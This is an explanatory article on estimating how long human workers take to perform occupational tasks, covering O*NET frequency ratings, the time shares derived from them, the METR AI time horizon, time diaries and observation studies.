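# Estimating how long human workers take to perform occupational tasks

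## What a task duration is and why O*NET does not record it

A task duration is the working time a person needs to do one piece of work once, such as writing a particular report or examining a particular patient. Economists use durations to estimate how much labour a new technology could save. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) use them to judge which parts of a job a system could take over, since AI systems tend to fail more often on tasks that take humans longer. The fullest public list of what American workers do is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes occupations as bundles of tasks and records how often workers perform many of them, but not how long each task takes. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) points out that other public datasets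 do not provide this information either. Researchers have therefore had to estimate durations using frequency ratings, time diaries, direct observation, surveys of workers and, more recently, language models.

### Occupations, task statements and ratings

The current release, O*NET 31.0, covers 1,016 occupations and contains 18,838 task statements. Each task statement is one sentence describing a piece of work in exactly one occupation, so record-keeping by nurses and record-keeping by barbers are separate entries. O*NET's *Task Statements* file also divides tasks into core and supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of the workers surveyed call it relevant to their job and its importance averages at least 3 on a five-point scale. Tasks that miss either threshold are supplemental.

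The ratings come from people who hold the jobs or, for some occupations, from experts on them. The registered nurse version of the U.S. Department of Labor's *Establishment Work Activities Questionnaire* (2025) defines a task as "an action or set of actions performed together to accomplish an objective" and lists 29 of them. The nurse marks whether each task is relevant to the job and, if it is, how often the job involves it and how important it is. Importance has five grades. Frequency has seven, which O*NET's *Task Categories* file labels yearly or less, more than yearly, more than monthly, more than weekly, daily, several times daily, and hourly or more. The nurse can then write in up to five more tasks. The questionnaire has no question about how long a task takes.

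O*NET's published *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations on the same three scales (frequency, importance and relevance) and has no column for time. An example task in the file's documentation has nine rows, one for each frequency category, one for importance and one for relevance. All the workers surveyed called this task relevant, its importance averaged 4.84 out of 5, and 83% of them performed it daily. Only 61 workers answered the frequency question, and the 95% confidence interval around the 83% runs from 50% to 96%, so even the frequency estimates can be quite imprecise. O*NET's full list of rating scales includes "Hours Per Week" and "% Time", but these belong to other parts of the database and are not linked to individual tasks.

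### Why a task statement has no length

A duration belongs to a task instance, which is one concrete occasion or example of a task statement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of writing the third chapter of a particular novel, which is an instance of the statement "Write fiction or nonfiction prose". The statement itself does not specify how much to write, so it could describe writing a paragraph or a trilogy.

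The nurses' questionnaire contains many such cases. An instance of "Hand items to surgeons during operations" lasts a few seconds if it means passing one instrument, but can last most of a day if it means a whole operation. "Maintain accurate, detailed reports and records" covers both a line in a patient's chart and a long report on an accident in the ward. "Engage in research activities related to nursing" could mean reading an article or helping to run a clinical trial for two years.

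This vagueness affects the frequency ratings too. A nurse who counts each chart entry as an instance of record-keeping will tick "hourly or more often", while a colleague who counts only the end-of-shift report will tick "daily", even though the two may spend the same number of hours on records. Frequency and duration both depend on where one instance stops and the next begins, although total time on the task does not. Multiplying a frequency from one source by a duration from another therefore assumes that both sources divide the work into instances in the same way.

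Some task surveys ask about time. In *The Construct Validity of Task Inventory Ratings* (2000), workers and supervisors in two jobs rated tasks on time spent, importance, difficulty to learn and the seriousness of errors. The O*NET survey grew out of a different format. According to the National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010), a chapter of its review of the database, the developers of the prototype took 7 to 30 critical tasks for each of 80 groups of jobs from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an older catalogue of jobs, and asked workers to rate the importance and frequency of each task. The developers expected each worker to need 60 to 90 minutes to complete a package of questionnaires, and only 181 of the 661 workplaces that received packages passed any on to their staff. In 1998 the Department of Labor set up a working group to make the questionnaires less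 burdensome.

That experience makes a reluctance to add questions easy to understand, and a question about time would have been unusually hard to write. A nurse cannot sensibly say how long nursing research takes without knowing which piece of research the question refers to. The survey would have needed to define a typical instance for each of some 18,800 statements, or respondents would have answered about different things.

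New tasks also enter the database without durations. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how write-in suggestions from workers and experts become new task statements, which later surveys rate for relevance, importance and frequency. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026), a request for public comment that closed in August 2026, sought ideas for improving O*NET's timeliness, granularity and interoperability. Collecting task durations would make O*NET more granular.

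### Duration, weekly hours and time share

People who talk about "the time a task takes" may mean any of three quantities. Duration per occurrence is the working time a person needs to do one instance of the task once. Hours per week is the total time a worker puts into the task in a week, over however many instances come up. Time share is the fraction of an occupation's working time that goes to the task. An identity links them:

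time share = (occurrences per year × hours per occurrence) ÷ total annual hours

In O*NET, credit analysts' work includes studying financial statements to judge the risk of lending. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) cites this task as an example of complex work in several steps, from data analysis through risk evaluation to a decision. If an analyst works 2,000 hours a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) and carries out 200 credit assessments of 3 hours each, the assessments take 600 hours. That is 12 hours a week, or a time share of 30%. Of two imaginary colleagues, one runs quick checks on small loans and the other assesses large corporate borrowers.

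| Analyst's work | Occurrences per year | Hours per occurrence | Hours per week | Time share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 2,400 | 0.25 | 12 | 30% |
| Medium loans | 200 | 3 | 12 | 30% |
| Large corporate loans | 10 | 60 | 12 | 30% |

The three analysts share the same task statement and the same time share, but their task durations differ by a factor of 240. Time share alone is therefore not enough to calculate duration, and neither is frequency alone. Duration equals time share times total hours, divided by the number of occurrences. O*NET gives frequency only in ranges, which researchers must first convert into counts.

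The identity holds exactly for one worker, but it can fail for averages across an occupation, because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. Suppose one worker writes 10 reports a year at 10 hours each and another writes 100 at 1 hour each. Both spend 100 hours a year on reports. The average frequency is 55 and the average of the two workers' durations is 5.5 hours, and multiplying these gives about 300 hours, three times the true figure. The calculation is correct if duration is averaged over reports instead of workers. The 110 reports take 200 hours in total, or about 1.8 hours each, and multiplying that by 55 gives 100 hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who base their estimates of time shares on this identity, avoid the problem by assuming that a task's frequency is independent of its duration. That assumption will often be false, since people who do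 a task many times a day are likely to be doing small versions of it.

Duration here means working time, not calendar time, so a report that takes six hours to write has a duration of six hours even if its author spends three weeks waiting for the figures. Duration also depends on who does the work, because a skilled worker may finish in a fraction of the time that the average member of the occupation needs. Both points matter in research on AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) count a month of work as 167 hours. They also found that, on one set of software repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The contractors were capable programmers too, but they lacked familiarity with the project.

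### The AI time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon, the measure that most forecasts based on task durations now use. An AI system's time horizon is the human task duration at which its fitted success rate equals a stated level, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the system itself works, which is usually much less.

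To measure it, the team first timed skilled people on a collection of 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from about a second to 30 hours. For most tasks they took the geometric mean of the successful attempts (the average on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating) and called it *t*. They then ran each AI system on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

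probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. For each system, the fit produces *h*, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task's human duration *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted probability of success is one half.

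The human times in this formula come from people who, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had about five years of relevant experience on average but little or no knowledge of the project in front of them. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. An employee who does similar work every day would probably be quicker. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of economically valuable work, so it is risky to apply a horizon measured on software tasks to nursing records or credit assessments.

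Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, even within software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

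Forecasters who compare occupational tasks with a time horizon need the duration per occurrence, because a horizon describes single tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. By the same reasoning, the fifteen-minute loan checks fall well inside a one-hour horizon and the sixty-hour assessments fall outside it, although the two analysts each spend 12 hours a week on the task. Estimates of productivity need the time share instead. If AI halved the time for every assessment, both analysts would save 15% of their working year, or 300 hours, regardless of how long a single assessment takes. Counting tasks instead of measuring their time share can mislead badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find that 44% of massage therapists' tasks are "exposed", meaning that a language model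 could substantially shorten them, when core tasks count fully and supplemental ones count half. These are mostly tasks such as planning treatments and keeping records, and the team estimates that they fill only 16% of a therapist's working time. For actuaries, 37% of tasks are highly exposed, but those tasks take up an estimated 89% of working hours.

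## Turning O*NET frequency ratings into shares of working time

O*NET collects three ratings for each task, and frequency comes closest to measuring the task's share of the work. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, convert the frequency ratings of 12,495 tasks into yearly counts, and the counts into shares of each occupation's work. O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so they assume that doing a task once takes the same time for every task in an occupation, and the accuracy of the shares depends on this assumption.

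### From ratings to yearly counts

Only workers who call a task relevant rate its frequency, so O*NET's published frequency percentages describe only the people who do the task. If 5% of an occupation's workers do a task daily and the rest never do it, the task has the same frequency ratings as one that every worker in the occupation does daily.

Bouquet and Sheffi correct for this by adding an eighth category, "never". If *R* is the proportion of workers who call the task relevant, and *F*ᵣ is the proportion of those workers who choose frequency category *r*, then the proportions across the whole occupation are:

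*p*₀ = 1 − *R* (never)

*p*ᵣ = *R* × *F*ᵣ (for each of the seven frequency categories)

They then replace each category with a number of occurrences per year, based on a working year of 260 eight-hour days. "Daily" becomes 260, "several times daily" becomes 780 (three times a day) and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080 (eight times a day). The other categories involve more guesswork. "Yearly or less" counts as once a year, "more than yearly" as 4 times, "more than monthly" as 24 and "more than weekly" as 104. Averaging these counts over all workers gives the expected annual flow, which is the number of times the average worker in the occupation does the task in a year:

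*μ* = Σ *w*ᵣ × *p*ᵣ

where *w*ᵣ is the yearly count for category *r*.

The table below shows the calculation for an invented task that 80% of workers call relevant. The percentages come from *Developing a method for measuring time spent on green tasks*, a 2022 method from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) that also adds a "never" category.

| Frequency category | Workers who do the task | All workers | Times per year | Contribution to the average |
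|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly or less | 5% | 4% | 1 | 0.04 |
| More than yearly | 10% | 8% | 4 | 0.32 |
| More than monthly | 10% | 8% | 24 | 1.92 |
| More than weekly | 20% | 16% | 104 | 16.64 |
| Daily | 30% | 24% | 260 | 62.40 |
| Several times daily | 15% | 12% | 780 | 93.60 |
| Hourly or more | 10% | 8% | 2,080 | 166.40 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 341.32 |

The average worker does this task about 341 times a year. Almost half of that comes from the 8% of workers who answered "hourly or more", so a few answers in the top category can change the result a great deal. For the example task in O*NET's documentation, which 83% of workers perform daily, the expected average is about 371 times a year, and 39% of that comes from the 7% of workers who chose "hourly or more". The 95% confidence interval around the 7% runs from under 1% to 40%, which corresponds to between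 17 and 838 occurrences a year from the top category alone.

The figure of 2,080 also caps a category that has no upper limit. A cashier may scan hundreds of items an hour, and under the equal-duration assumption, counting each scan separately would assign scanning nearly all of the cashier's working time, however little it took. The cap limits that error by undercounting the scans.

Bouquet and Sheffi also estimate how much sampling error carries over into the flows. O*NET publishes a standard error for each percentage but not the correlations between these errors, which must exist because the percentages add up to 100. Among the covariance matrices that match the published errors and satisfy this constraint, they choose the one with the smallest sum of squared entries for each task. They then drop 720 tasks, mostly because the sparse survey data forced the variance to an extreme value,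 which leaves 11,775 tasks in 661 occupations.

### From counts to shares

With *d* for a task's average duration per occurrence, the true time share of task *k* among all the tasks *j* in an occupation is:

time share of *k* = (*μ*ₖ × *d*ₖ) ÷ Σ (*μ*ⱼ × *d*ⱼ)

Bouquet and Sheffi set every *d* to 1, which leaves each task's share of all occurrences:

estimated share of *k* = *μ*ₖ ÷ Σ *μ*ⱼ

They illustrate the result with Farm Labor Contractors, who recruit and manage crews of agricultural workers. The occupation's seven tasks in their data occur about 1,960 times a year in total. Supervising employees accounts for 471 of these occurrences, so its estimated share of working time is 24%. The shares are 17% for paying wages, 7% for furnishing tools, and 6% for directing and transporting workers to work sites. The standard errors are large, at 5.4 percentage points for supervision and 7.3 for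 paying wages, and they reflect only sampling error in the survey, not any error from assuming that every occurrence takes the same amount of time.

If 1,960 occurrences took equal shares of a 2,080-hour working year, each would last about 64 minutes. A contractor would then spend as long handing out tools, which may take a few minutes, as on each spell of supervision, which may take a whole afternoon.

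The shares contain no information about how durations differ between tasks. Converting an estimated share back into a duration cancels out the task's frequency and gives 64 minutes for every task in the occupation. Forecasters therefore cannot use these shares to compare the durations of single tasks with an AI time horizon.

### What the shares look like

Bouquet and Sheffi regroup the tasks into 290 US Census occupations to link the shares to data on employment and wages. These occupations cover about 65% of American labour input, and the median one has 19 tasks. On average, the most frequent task accounts for 12% of an occupation's implied labour, the top three for 31% and the top five for 46%. An even split among 19 tasks would give the top three 16%. Weighting occupations by employment lowers the top three's share slightly, to 29%.

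These figures show that a few tasks make up a large share of all task occurrences. Their share of working time also depends on how long each one takes. If the most frequent tasks are mostly short, working hours could be spread more evenly across tasks than occurrences are, or be concentrated in different tasks.

Bouquet and Sheffi also use the shares to estimate how much work AI could affect, combining them with task labels from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. Tasks that a chatbot alone could shorten by at least half make up 15% of implied labour. Tasks that would need additional software built on a language model to be shortened that much make up another 42%, and account for 51% of wages. These percentages depend on the assumption of equal durations.

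Other researchers can reuse the estimates in pibou's Hugging Face dataset, *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, which has yearly counts and shares for every O*NET release from version 20.1 onwards.

### How frequency can mislead

An imaginary accountant answers clients' questions 780 times a year, at 10 minutes each, and compiles 24 reports a year, at 10 hours each. The questions take 130 hours and the reports take 240. Questions therefore take up 35% of the time spent on these two tasks and reports 65%, whereas shares based on frequency alone would be 97% and 3%.

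An error this large would badly distort an estimate of the time AI could save. If AI halved the time spent on reports and didn't change the time spent on questions, the accountant would save 120 of the 370 hours, or 32%. An estimate based on the frequency-based shares would be 1.5%.

The accountant in this example answers questions 32.5 times as often as they compile reports, so reports take more total time only if each one lasts more than 32.5 times as long as a question. Here each one lasts 60 times as long. Bouquet and Sheffi consider durations unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten, and with a tenfold difference the questions would still take 76% of the time. Their confidence in frequency therefore depends on their belief about the range of durations, which surveys of workers can test.

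It also rests on how frequency and duration vary together. Since a task's yearly hours are its frequency multiplied by its duration, the variance of yearly hours on a logarithmic scale is:

Var(log *μ* + log *d*) = Var(log *μ*) + Var(log *d*) + 2 Cov(log *μ*, log *d*)

The yearly counts range from 1 to 2,080, so the first term may well be much larger than the second. But if rare tasks tend to be long, the covariance is negative and cancels some of the variation in frequency. In the extreme case, a task that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long, so every task fills the same number of hours and knowing its frequency doesn't help estimate its share of time. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that rare tasks may take longer and that their method may underweight infrequent "deep work". They call for calibrating the durations with time-use data.

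### What the robustness tests establish

Bouquet and Sheffi first checked whether their results depended on the yearly counts they chose. They tried an "aggressive" set (0, 1, 6, 52, 156, 365, 1,095 and 2,920), which assumes work on all 365 days of the year, and a "compressed" set (0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100), which gives much less weight to frequent tasks. For 9,821 tasks, they compared the resulting shares with the originals using R², the fraction of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. R² was 0.97 for the compressed counts and 0.67 for the aggressive counts. The ranking of tasks changed little, with rank correlations of 0.99 for the compressed counts and 0.91 for the aggressive counts.

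Strangely, the aggressive counts made more difference. Multiplying every count by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, and the aggressive counts for daily, several-times-daily and hourly tasks are all 1.4 times the originals. The compressed counts cut the weight of an hourly task from eight times that of a daily task to four times. Bouquet and Sheffi attribute the lower R² to the aggressive counts for monthly and weekly tasks, but those tasks add little to most totals. The results would make more sense if the two labels had been swapped, which would also fit the R² of 0.69 between the two alternative sets. If so, the shares are more sensitive to a flatter scale than the paper suggests.

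For the duration test, Bouquet and Sheffi used a language model to label each task as routine, meaning a worker could do it by following explicit rules, or non-routine. They then multiplied the duration of every non-routine task by the same factor and compared the new shares with the originals. R² was 0.86 at a factor of two, stayed above 0.71 for factors up to three, and fell to 0.56 at a factor of five.

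A moderate difference in task length between routine and non-routine work would therefore leave most of the variation in the shares intact. This is useful because non-routine work is an obvious place to look for longer tasks. But R² measures how well the original shares agree with adjusted shares built from the same frequency ratings, not how well either set agrees with the hours people work, so it could be high even if both sets were wrong.

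The test also changes the shares less than its factors suggest. In an occupation where every task is non-routine, the factor cancels out and the shares stay the same. Tasks with the same label are still assumed to take equally long, even if one is a five-minute consultation and the other a five-day investigation. An R² calculated across thousands of tasks can also hide large errors in particular jobs. For example, in a job with one routine and one non-routine task of equal frequency, a factor of five changes the shares from 50% each to 17% and 83%. For the accountant, making reports five times as long as questions gives shares of 87% and 13%, still far from the true 35% and 65%.

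### Assuming that rare tasks take longer

ONS needed time shares to estimate how much of Britain's work goes to environmentally beneficial tasks. It gave each frequency category a weight equal to the fraction of a worker's total time that a task in that category would take. The weights rise only from 0.02 for "yearly or less" to 0.16 for "hourly or more", a ratio of 8 to 1, while the frequencies themselves differ by 2,080 to 1. ONS reasoned that an hourly task might take only five minutes each hour, while a yearly task might be an annual report that takes several days.

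The following table shows the durations these weights imply. We calculated them by treating each weight as a fraction of a 2,080-hour year and dividing the resulting hours by Bouquet and Sheffi's yearly counts.

| Frequency category | ONS time weight | Hours per year | Times per year | Implied duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly or less | 0.02 | 41.6 | 1 | 41.6 hours |
| More than yearly | 0.03 | 62.4 | 4 | 15.6 hours |
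| More than monthly | 0.06 | 124.8 | 24 | 5.2 hours |
| More than weekly | 0.08 | 166.4 | 104 | 1.6 hours |
| Daily | 0.10 | 208.0 | 260 | 48 minutes |
| Several times daily | 0.13 | 270.4 | 780 | 21 minutes |
| Hourly or more | 0.16 | 332.8 | 2,080 | 10 minutes |

The ONS weights imply that a yearly task lasts about 260 times as long as an hourly one, although Bouquet and Sheffi cite the ONS work as a precedent for setting all durations equal. The implied durations fall gradually from a week's work to ten minutes as tasks become more frequent. They look plausible enough, and are easier to believe than 64 minutes for every task, but they are not measurements. ONS chose the weights after reviewing typical tasks in each frequency category and running regressions across occupations, and calls them "fairly arbitrary". The weights also give every task in a category the same duration, so a daily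 phone call counts for as much as a daily shift at a machine.

### Simpler weights

Many researchers have weighted tasks in simpler ways instead of estimating time. The simplest is to count every task equally. This needs no ratings, so it covers tasks that O*NET's surveys have not reached, and anyone can reproduce it. But the weights then depend on how O*NET divides up a job. If the database split "maintain records and reports" into two statements, record-keeping would count twice as much even though nobody's work had changed.

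Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks equally and also tried giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. The second option reduces the influence of tasks that few workers perform or that matter little to the job, without relying on small differences in ratings. But the two-to-one ratio is only a convention, and the cutoff between core and supplemental tasks is abrupt, so a task of high importance gets full weight if 67% of workers call it relevant and half weight if 66% do.

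Importance ratings allow finer distinctions. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) weight each task by 2 to the power of its importance, multiplied by the proportion of workers who call it relevant. One extra point on the five-point importance scale therefore doubles a task's weight. They use these weights to estimate how much of each occupation overlaps with the work people bring to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Importance is a reasonable guide to which tasks define a job, but a poor guide to how many hours those tasks take. A hospital could hardly employ a nurse who couldn't resuscitate a patient, yet resuscitation may take up very little of a nurse's year.

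Tomlinson and colleagues use the same yearly counts as Bouquet and Sheffi for a different purpose. They multiply the counts by employment to estimate how often the American workforce performs each of 332 broader work activities. This requires no assumption about duration.

The choice of weights matters because the alternatives agree only loosely. Bouquet and Sheffi found that their frequency-based shares correlated at 0.47 with importance weights, 0.40 with relevance weights and 0.31 with core and supplemental weights. They used wages to test which weights best capture the allocation of labour. They expected workers to earn more in occupations that concentrate on a few tasks, especially non-routine ones, because concentration there could reflect expertise. With the frequency-based shares, a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration was associated with about 6% higher hourly wages,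 and the association was weaker in more routine occupations. With importance weights, greater concentration was associated with about 4% lower wages, and with core and supplemental weights there was no clear association.

This is some evidence that frequency captures a feature of jobs that the other ratings miss, but only weak evidence that the feature is working time. The test assumes that specialisation raises pay, and jobs whose task occurrences are concentrated in a few tasks could have higher wages even if their hours were much more or much less concentrated.

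Another argument for equal weights is that they give the correct time shares if duration is inversely proportional to frequency, just as frequency-based weights do if duration is constant. The compressed counts and the ONS weights fall between these two cases. The next table shows the durations that each set of weights implies and the shares it gives to the accountant's two tasks.

| Weights | Implied duration of a yearly task relative to an hourly one | Questions (780 × 10 minutes) | Reports (24 × 10 hours) |
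|---|---|---|---|
| Bouquet and Sheffi's yearly counts | 1 | 97% | 3% |
| Compressed counts | 21 | 91% | 9% |
| ONS time weights | 260 | 68% | 32% |
| Equal weights | 2,080 | 50% | 50% |
| Actual hours | – | 35% | 65% |

For this accountant, equal weights come closest to the actual time shares, even though they ignore the frequency ratings. The order would reverse for a job whose frequent tasks took as long as its rare ones. O*NET data are not enough to tell which kind of job is more common. Some researchers have asked language models to estimate time shares instead, but records of how people spend their working time are needed to find out which weights are most accurate.

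## Time diaries and direct observation of work

Researchers can find out how people spend their working time by asking them to account for a recent day or by watching them work. In the American Time Use Survey, thousands of people a year describe everything they did the day before. It measures working hours well, but it treats almost everything a person does at work as one activity. Observers and software logs can time individual tasks, but only in a small number of occupations.

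### How the survey collects a day

Census Bureau interviewers have collected the diaries for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) since January 2003. They draw on households that have finished the country's monthly labour force survey and choose one person aged 15 or over from each. BLS's *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports a sample of about 6,100 people for 2025. Each person gives one telephone interview about one day. Half are assigned a weekend day, so BLS weights the results to restore the normal balance of the week. There are no diaries for September 30 to November 11, 2025, because a government shutdown stopped the interviews.

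The interviewer asks what the person was doing at 4 a.m. the previous day, then works forward to 4 a.m. on the day of the call. For each activity, the person says how long it lasted and, in most cases, where they were and who was with them. If the person was doing two things at once and cannot separate them, the interviewer records only the main one.

This part of the interview is an unscripted conversation. The *American Time Use Survey* chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods explains that interviewers keep stressing the word "yesterday" so that people describe the actual day, not a typical one. Even so, *Work Hours* (2011) warns that many people cannot remember what they did and may substitute a habitual activity. For example, someone who usually starts work at nine may say nine even if they started at 8:40.

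Two coders then independently give each activity a six-digit code, and a third person settles any disagreements.

### One code for a main job

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* classifies life outside work in more detail than work itself. It has 32 codes for household activities, including separate ones for laundry, interior cleaning and sewing, and it has separate codes for baseball, softball, fencing and rodeo competitions. Work in a person's main job has one code, 050101, which covers both a surgeon operating and a cashier scanning groceries. A few other codes cover second jobs, security checks and social activities that form part of a job, such as golf with clients.

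Interviewers have little reason to ask for more detail. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Questionnaire*, "Working at main job" is one of 12 common activities that interviewers can enter by number instead of typing out. According to the bureau's *American Time Use Survey User's Guide* (2009), the software then assigns the activity code automatically, and coders cannot change it.

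Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025), interviewers and coders leave out the separate activities within an employee's working day. The policy is stated most clearly in a rule about high school students, whose school day is treated the same way. Most details that a worker volunteers are also lost, because reading for work gets the general work code, as do most other activities that the person identifies as part of the job.

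The following table shows how an imaginary accountant's day would appear.

| Time | What the accountant did | Coded activity |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00–8:10 | Answered a client's email at home | Work, main job |
| 8:10–8:40 | Drove to the office | Travel related to work |
| 8:40–12:30 | Answered six questions, attended a meeting and started a report | Work, main job |
| 12:30–1:30 | Had a business lunch with a client | Eating and drinking as part of job |
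| 1:30–5:30 | Finished the report | Work, main job |

The diary contains three spells of work, lasting 10, 230 and 240 minutes, which add up to eight hours. The first happens to match a single task, answering an email, but the codes don't identify it as that task. Work on the report took up part of the second spell and all of the third, so neither spell's length equals the total time spent on the report.

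### What the diaries can supply

The survey is a good source for the total hours that workers divide among their tasks. In 2025, full-time workers worked an average of 8.1 hours on the days they worked (8.5 on weekdays and 5.5 on weekend days). On days they worked, 35% of employed people did at least some of their work at home.

The diaries also show when work starts and stops. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, periods of work at home range from one minute spent checking email to shifts of more than 12 hours, and researchers can calculate when people in a particular occupation typically work. Since 2010, interviewers have also asked who was with the person during work, with separate answers for managers, subordinates, co-workers and customers. This gives a rough idea of how much work people do with others, but an entry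 for a four-hour period with both co-workers and customers does not show how long any one meeting lasted.

Total hours can expose impossible estimates of task durations, because all of an occupation's tasks have to fit into the working year. The farm labor contractors in Bouquet and Sheffi's data perform tasks about 1,960 times a year. At an estimated average of two hours each time, this work would take 3,920 hours, or about 15 hours on each of 260 working days. The diaries could show that the durations were too long overall, or that the frequencies were too high, but not which task was responsible.

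Household activities offer a more direct comparison for the few paid jobs that resemble them, such as cooking, cleaning and gardening. In 2025, people who prepared food or cleaned up afterwards on a given day spent an average of 65 minutes on it. Those who worked on a lawn or garden averaged 1.9 hours, and those who did household management, such as paperwork, averaged 55 minutes. These are daily totals, so three meals that took 20 minutes each would count as an hour. Researchers can use the public data files to measure each spell separately. But cooking dinner for a family differs from preparing a restaurant's evening service, and professional cooks have more practice and better equipment.

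### Joining diaries to tasks

Since the diaries don't record work tasks, researchers can connect them to task data only through the respondent's occupation. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, do this to study whether AI has changed working hours. They score each occupation's exposure to AI by using a language model to compare descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents, then assign that score to every diary from someone in the occupation. Their main sample covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector.

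One study found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer. After the release of ChatGPT, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI was associated with an extra 3.75 hours of work a week. Over the whole study period, the same move in exposure to AI in general was associated with an extra 2.25 hours a week.

The matching step gives everyone in an occupation the same score, although they may spend their days on very different tasks. The outcome is also total working time, so if accountants worked longer after ChatGPT arrived, the diaries cannot show whether they took longer over each report, wrote more reports or took on new duties.

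Adding O*NET's task statements in the same way would not help, because every accountant's diary would get the same list of tasks, with no record of how long each one took. The occupations also match imperfectly, because the survey uses the Census Bureau's occupational classification, which is coarser than O*NET's. For example, O*NET lists acute care nurses and critical care nurses separately from other registered nurses, while the Census classification groups them together.

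The sample would be too small for most occupations even if interviewers did record tasks. About 49% of people work on a given weekday and 18% on a weekend day or holiday. Half of the diaries fall on weekends, so the 2025 sample should contain roughly 2,000 days with any work. That is about seven days per occupation if they are spread evenly over the 290 Census occupations that Bouquet and Sheffi used. A task that each worker does once a year would appear in about one working day in 260. Pooling 20 years of diaries would give a larger sample, but would mix present-day work with the work of 2006.

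### Asking about broad kinds of work

Some surveys avoid the problem of listing tasks by asking about kinds of work found in every job. The National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth have followed two groups of Americans since they were young, one born in 1957–1964 and the other in 1980–1984. Between 2016 and 2018, both surveys included seven questions about tasks at work. Three ask how much of their time people spend on physical tasks, on short repetitive tasks, and on managing or supervising. The others ask how often people solve complicated problems or use advanced mathematics, the usual length of the documents they read, and how much face-to-face contact they have with people other than colleagues.

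Among about 3,600 workers in the older group, 48% spent at least half their time on physical tasks, 43% on repetitive ones and 29% on managing or supervising. The categories overlap, since packing boxes is both physical and repetitive, so the answers do not divide the working day into separate parts.

The question about problems comes closest to measuring duration, because it asks how often people face problems that take at least 30 minutes to solve. In the older group, 72% of workers faced such problems at least once a week, including 91% of managers and 42% of transportation workers. Tasks this long therefore seem to be a regular part of most jobs. But the answers do not show which tasks these were, or how much longer than 30 minutes they took.

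The surveys also show how much jobs differ within an occupation. In the older group, detailed occupation accounts for 47% of the variation in time spent on physical tasks, 32% of the variation for managing and 23% for repetitive tasks. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because people interpret questions differently and make mistakes. But workers with the same job title clearly do not all divide their time the same way, and a single time share for each O*NET task hides those differences.

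### Watching people work

In a time-and-motion study, an observer follows a worker and records when each activity starts and stops, which can supply information that diaries and general questions leave out. The method grew out of the stopwatch studies that the engineer Frederick Taylor made famous in American factories in the late nineteenth century. It measures the duration of each spell of work directly, but the observer must link spells of the same task, such as when a nurse starts a note, answers a call bell and returns to the note.

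It suits short tasks best. Suppose an observer watches for *W* hours, starting at a random point in continuous work. A task that lasts *d* hours will overlap with the visit if it starts at any time from *d* hours before the observer arrives until the observer leaves, a span of *W* + *d* hours. The observer will see the whole task only if it starts in the first *W* − *d* hours. So, for tasks shorter than the visit:

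fraction of overlapping tasks seen in full = (*W* − *d*) ÷ (*W* + *d*)

During an eight-hour visit, an observer would see 88% of the half-hour tasks that overlap the visit in full, but only 33% of the four-hour tasks. Averaging only the tasks seen in full would make tasks look shorter than they are. An observer could never see all of a sixty-hour credit assessment in one visit.

Work sampling needs less of the observer's time. The statistician L. H. C. Tippett developed it in British textile mills in the 1930s. Instead of watching continuously, the observer notes what people are doing at random moments, or the workers note it themselves when a device prompts them. The fraction of moments spent on a task estimates its time share. If the true share is *p* and there are *n* independent moments, the standard error is:

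√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If nurses are writing records at 250 of 1,000 observed moments, the estimated share of their time is 25%, or two hours of an eight-hour shift, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger if many of the moments come from the same nurse or the same shift. Converting any time share into a time per task requires a count of the tasks. In this example, each record would take about five minutes if a nurse wrote 24 per shift, or half an hour if she wrote four.

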